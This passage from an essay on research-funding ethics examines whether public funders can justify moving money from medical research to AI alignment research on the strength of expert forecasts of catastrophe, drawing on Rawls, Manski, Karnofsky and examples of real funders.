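These cases show that E3 does not describe what funders do. Health and science funders have acted on expert judgement about unprecedented harms for at least 50 years, sometimes with no probability at all. An agency that rejected AI forecasts because it never considers such evidence would be wrong about its own history. It would have to explain why AI is different, which it might be able to do by citing, for example, the cost of the grants or the lack of a tested remedy.

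These precedents do not show that funders should act on unprecedented harms. The US government's swine flu decisions in 1976 owed a lot to fear of blame, memories of the 1918 pandemic and some advisers' hopes that the programme would prove the value of preventive medicine. Officials might have done better if they had stated probabilities or waited for a second outbreak. If the practice is mistaken, consistency would not justify an agency repeating it for AI.

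No one can calculate a success rate from these examples either. Only swine flu has a clear result, since the other harms may still be decades away, or the funders' own actions may have prevented them. The examples are also a biased sample, because people write histories of warnings that governments acted on and of ignored warnings that came true, but rarely of the many ignored warnings that came to nothing. A supporter of exclusion would most want to count those cases.

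## What a public funder can justify to the public

E4 requires an agency to be able to defend a decision to the people who lose by it, and citing precedents may not be enough. Suppose a science agency moves $10 million from kidney disease research to alignment research because a panel of experts put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3%. If kidney patients ask why and the agency can say only that the experts thought so, supporters of exclusion think it has failed those patients, even if the 3% estimate is right.

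### The argument from public justification

E4 draws on a tradition in political philosophy associated with John Rawls. People in a free society disagree deeply, so the state should use its power over them only for reasons they could all be expected to accept. Applied to research funding, the argument is:

- A state that imposes a cost on people owes them a justification.
- The justification fails if it depends on a belief that reasonable people can reject.
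- Reasonable people can reject any particular probability of AI catastrophe.
- A funder that moves money because of such a probability imposes a cost on those who lose the money.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but the harm they have in mind is a loss of freedom. They also argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast, unlike someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby, has to give reasons, and can get them only from the forecaster.

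People can reasonably reject any precise estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, including a very low one. Even the AI experts in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after months of argument. When a state is considering a restriction, such disagreement favours leaving people alone, because liberal theories treat freedom as the default. A research budget has no such default, because if the agency doesn't spend the money on alignment, it will spend it on something else. It has to justify that choice too, including to taxpayers who fear AI.

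Rawls applied the strict test mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice. He thought citizens could settle much ordinary spending, such as money for museums and national parks, by voting. Kidney patients do lose out when funding for kidney research shrinks, but people don't have a right to a particular research budget the way they have a right to speak or vote.

The strict test would also rule out most basic science. In the 1960s, the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs with money from the US National Science Foundation. An enzyme from one of these bacteria later made it practical to copy DNA quickly, and laboratories used that technique to test for COVID-19. No forecast of this benefit could have satisfied every reasonable taxpayer in 1965. Agencies defend such grants by pointing to the record of basic research as a whole and to fair competition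 among proposals.

Supporters of exclusion can fairly answer that Brock did not win the money by claiming a 3% chance of saving a billion lives. Alignment research can compete for grants as a branch of computer science with interesting open questions. E4 can reasonably forbid letting it skip that competition because of a number that many people have good reason to doubt.

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a more practical test in 1997, for health insurers deciding which treatments to cover. They assumed that fair-minded people would keep disagreeing about priorities, so they asked for a fair procedure. The insurer publishes its decisions and reasons, relies only on reasons that fair-minded people consider relevant, lets people appeal, and answers to someone who enforces these rules. This version of E4 requires that kidney patients be able to see how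 the agency used the 3% and to challenge it, even if they never accept the figure.

### Alarming forecasts from every cause

If a frightening estimate can win funding, advocates of every cause have a reason to produce one. A campaigner could claim that some disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing 34 million Americans, which comes to 340 expected deaths a year. The agency could not easily prove the claim wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine predicting an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, and they complain that people have stopped asking for it when the subject is AI.

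Disease advocates also have an incentive to overstate their problem. When the Global Burden of Disease study began in the early 1990s, one of its aims was to separate estimates from advocacy, because the child deaths claimed for different diseases added up to more than the number of children who died. Its researchers now scale the estimates for all causes to fit a fixed total, so an advocate who argues that one disease causes more deaths has to accept that others cause fewer.

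A funder could apply a similar constraint to catastrophes by asking one panel to forecast all of them together. An advocate who claimed 20% for supervolcanoes alone would have to explain why that exceeded the 15% that LEAP's median expert gave for all causes together under rapid AI progress. The constraint would be weaker than the one for diseases because it would rest on forecasts rather than government death counts, but it would still stop advocates for each cause from choosing their own experts and estimates.

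The funder should also choose the questions and the panel itself, before it knows who will apply for the money. This makes deliberate exaggeration much harder, but it does little when a cause's supporters sincerely believe an alarming forecast and are numerous enough to fill a panel.

### Experts with an interest in the answer

AI safety is a small field, and much of its money comes from a few sources. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving also funded the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. A sceptical patient could point out that one charity pays for a lot of the research, some of the measurements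 and some of the forecasts. Shared funding doesn't make any of them wrong, but it does make them less independent than a list of separate organisations suggests.

Government bodies also have ties to AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute can't legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). This gives the institute some reason to avoid offending the companies, which may lead it to understate or overstate the danger. AI companies might want the public to think their products are safe, or that they are powerful enough to be dangerous.

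Medical funders routinely face this problem, since the people who know most about a disease usually want money to study it. They ask for declarations of interest and keep applicants out of decisions on their own proposals. A funder can also check whether its decision would change if it left out the forecasts of experts who have a stake in it. In the earlier example, alignment research broke even at 1.25%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who mostly had no career in AI safety, gave a median above that, so using their median instead of the AI experts' would not change the decision.

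That check does not cover the share of the risk that the research would remove, which the calculation also depends on. Applicants would usually supply this figure themselves, and if the true share were a tenth of what they claimed, neither group's median forecast would justify the grant. A funder worried about experts' conflicts of interest should therefore worry at least as much about a grant's promised effect as about the forecast of catastrophe.

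### What present patients can claim

Patients may have a complaint that no amount of honesty about the forecast would answer. They are ill now, and the victims of an AI catastrophe may never exist. In the earlier example, the health programme saves 100 lives. If a million people have the disease, each patient's risk of death falls by 1 in 10,000. The alignment research removes one hundred-thousandth of a 3% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, so each person's risk falls by

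0.1 × 0.03 × 0.00001 = 3 in 100 million.

A patient therefore stands to gain about 3,300 times as much from the health programme as anyone gains from the research. The research comes out ahead, with 240 expected lives saved to 100, only because the funder adds up tiny gains for 8 billion people.

Some philosophers, following T. M. Scanlon, think a decision should be justifiable to each person separately, and that many small claims can't simply add up to outweigh a large one. That view favors the patients, but it would also count against a food safety rule that slightly protects everyone if a treatment for a few very sick people cost the same. Public health agencies routinely adopt such rules, and few people think this wrongs the sick.

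A milder view gives extra weight to people at high risk without always putting them first. In this example, the funder would choose the health programme if it valued saving one patient's life more than saving 2.4 lives through the research. Some people will find that weight reasonable, and no forecast can show that they are wrong.

The choice between medical research and alignment research is only partly a choice between present patients and future victims. Medical research often takes a decade or more to produce a treatment, so many of the people it helps are not yet ill. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe in the next few decades are alive today. LEAP's median expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress. A kidney patient who is now 30 would be 54 by then. Patients would have a much stronger complaint against a health service that cut their dialysis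 to pay for alignment research than against a science agency that funded one fewer study.

### Manski and "incredible certitude"

So far, the need to justify funding to the public seems to favour burden figures, because patients can inspect the data behind them. But the economist Charles Manski has long criticised how governments present official estimates. In a 2011 article he used the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The office gave no range, although the law would change the behaviour of millions of people, employers and insurers.

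A health agency makes the same mistake if it quotes WHO's estimate of deaths from contaminated food without the uncertainty interval, whose upper end is about three times its lower end. Patients who see only the estimate can't tell how much of it depends on experts' judgement, and they may be no more able to assess it than they are to assess a forecast of AI catastrophe.

An agency that tells the public "experts say 10%" overstates the evidence. LEAP's 10% is a median, it assumes rapid AI progress, and many of the experts strongly disagree with it. Manski argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible, and that analysts should show what follows from weak assumptions before adding stronger ones. For AI, weak assumptions leave a range too wide to settle a choice between two grants.

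Manski accepts that governments have to act anyway. He often recommends dividing resources among several options and changing the shares as evidence comes in. One large funder of AI safety already does something similar.

### How three funders divide their money

GiveWell directs donors' money to health programmes with good evidence behind them. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025, more than $400 million in the first half of 2026, and a total that may reach $1 billion by the end of the year. With more money to spend, GiveWell has lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires from eight times its benchmark to six. Its donors know what they are paying for, and AI catastrophe is outside its field. GiveWell can exclude AI catastrophe without judging how probable it is, because other organisations work on AI.

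Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and GiveWell's recommendations. Its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It has also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, though it calls this a one-off surge (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

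Coefficient Giving (2025) describes measuring its health and wellbeing grants in common units, so that it can compare a vaccine with a project on lead poisoning. Its current standard for health is about $100 for each year of healthy life saved. For catastrophic risks, it finds formal calculations for single grants less useful and relies more on qualitative comparisons and intermediate goals. It does not rank the two kinds of grant together.

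*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave the original reasons for this. Karnofsky argued that comparisons between causes depended on poorly supported numbers and on moral questions that no data could answer. He also expected diminishing returns, and guessed that ten times as much money for a cause might accomplish only twice as much. Suppose that, with equal shares of a budget, nine causes would each achieve 1 unit of good and a tenth would achieve 5. Spreading the money achieves 9 + 5 = 14 units, while putting it all into the best cause achieves 5 × 2 = 10. Concentrating the money does more good only if the best cause is more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky admitted that his argument fails if one cause is better by orders of magnitude.

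Karnofsky's second argument suits a government better than a charity. In it, people with different values agree on rules before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the rest should pay for some of everyone's priorities, up to the point where returns diminish. A government holds money on behalf of people whose values differ in this way. But it would need a fair procedure for deciding which beliefs deserve a share, whereas Karnofsky could choose the ones he and his colleagues found plausible.

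With separate portfolios, someone must also decide how much money goes into each. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would divide its capital into "buckets" because a single measure would probably direct all of it to one worldview. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) acknowledges that some budget decisions between worldviews remain zero-sum.

Coefficient Giving publicly justifies spending more on AI by saying that powerful systems may arrive within a few years and that new organisations need time to grow. It does not cite a probability of catastrophe. It also gives AI progress as a secondary reason for spending its health money sooner, since AI that goes well could make the world richer and reduce the need for aid. A subjective forecast, mostly about AI's benefits, therefore already influences when one funder pays for bednets.

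A private funder can do this without satisfying E4. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation, and its typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator. A public agency working this way could hardly meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions. Private funding also affects how much a public grant adds. In 2016, Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year would probably fund the best work on AI risk. The field has grown since, but an agency that adds $10 million to a billion dollars of existing funding should explain what its money will pay for that nobody else would fund.

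The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, runs a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. The fund offers researchers up to £1 million each and awarded more than £27 million in its first round. That total includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so it is not all public money. The institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers. More than 800 applicants competed, and the institute shortlisted 101 proposals and chose 60.

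The fund is outside the health budget, so nobody compared its grants with asthma research. When the UK government launched the project, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the main barriers to people adopting AI, a lack of trust, and would help keep Britain competitive. It did not base its case on a probability of catastrophe. The institute also warns that future systems may work in ways people can't fully understand or control.

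People who consider a catastrophe very unlikely can accept the argument about trust, because they too want AI systems to do what they are told. Citizens can then support the same grant for different reasons, which is a good way to satisfy E4. But officials would be dishonest to use this argument if they care mainly about catastrophe and mention trust only because the public is more likely to accept it.

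The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on the same day in November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute to a parliamentary committee. The institute's directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The passages Burnham quoted contain no probability, and much of the money is for defending against cyberattacks that are already happening.

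### The four ways of using a forecast

Ranking AI catastrophe in the same table as disease burden is the hardest use of the forecasts to justify. Its rank would depend almost entirely on the estimated probability, so the agency would have to tell patients that they had lost out on funding because of an estimate that other informed people put a hundred times lower. At present, that explanation fails even the milder, procedural version of E4, because an appeal panel would have no good way to decide which estimate to use.

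A fixed sum is easier to defend because the funder has to justify its size only once, and a legislature can set it and answer to voters for it. If the legislature takes 0.1% from every part of a research budget, no single group of patients bears the cost, which meets Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about costs that fall unevenly. Voters could still ask why the sum was 0.1% and not 1%, and the legislature would have to say that it was a political judgement informed by a very wide range of estimates.

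An agency faces the fewest problems if it uses the forecast only as a reason to fund research. Reviewers choose among proposals on scientific merit, as they did for Brock's research on bacteria. The agency only has to claim that informed people consider the danger serious enough to study, and patients can check this by reading what those people wrote. The Alignment Project is close to this model, although its backers had already reserved the money for alignment.

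A qualitative warning can make a decision harder to challenge, even though it seems safer. The British letter's "could" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 60%, so someone who thinks the government is overreacting has no number to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor want to drop the numbers because officials misunderstand them. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for a probability about a thousand times lower. The example also weakens their case, because if Khan had only called herself a techno-optimist, nobody would have discovered the disagreement.

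### A reporting standard for forecasts

Health researchers already have a standard for explaining their estimates. In 2016, a group convened by WHO published the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), a checklist of 18 items. Researchers who follow it list their data sources and funders, describe each step of the analysis, share their results and computer code, and state which sources of uncertainty their intervals include. A funder could refuse to consider any forecast of catastrophe that did not come with similar information:

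- **Question:** the exact wording, the definition of the event and the deadline, with results from at least one other wording, such as odds instead of percentages.
- **Experts:** how the organisers chose them, how many refused or dropped out, who paid for the exercise and what the experts stand to gain.
- **Answers:** the full spread, including the extremes, with separate results for groups that have different interests.
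- **Tests:** scores on seed questions and on earlier short-range forecasts whose outcomes are now known.
- **Reasons:** the main arguments for high and low answers, and the evidence that would change them.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament for its openness. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect and publish totals of researchers' opinions. The tournament would meet most of this standard, since its organisers published the spread of answers and participants' reasons, and later scored the short-range questions.

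The standard would work best against false precision, because any quoted median would have to appear with its spread. It would help with experts' conflicts of interest by showing readers who paid each expert and whether the disinterested groups agreed. It would also make manipulation harder, since an advocate would need a panel willing to take tests and publish its reasons, though a panel of sincere believers could still meet every requirement.

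Patients could see why the experts said 3%, which would satisfy the duty to explain, but they could still reasonably reject the number. Openness also doesn't make an estimate accurate. GBD researchers follow the GATHER reporting standard, and their evidence on lead is still compatible with lead causing no deaths from heart disease or stroke. Following a reporting standard also doesn't determine how much extra weight to give people who are ill now.

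The same rules should apply to what applicants promise. A team that says its work would remove one hundred-thousandth of the risk should give a range, explain where the number came from and say what result would show it was too high. Funders could ask the same of heart disease researchers, who seldom have to state how many deaths a project will prevent.
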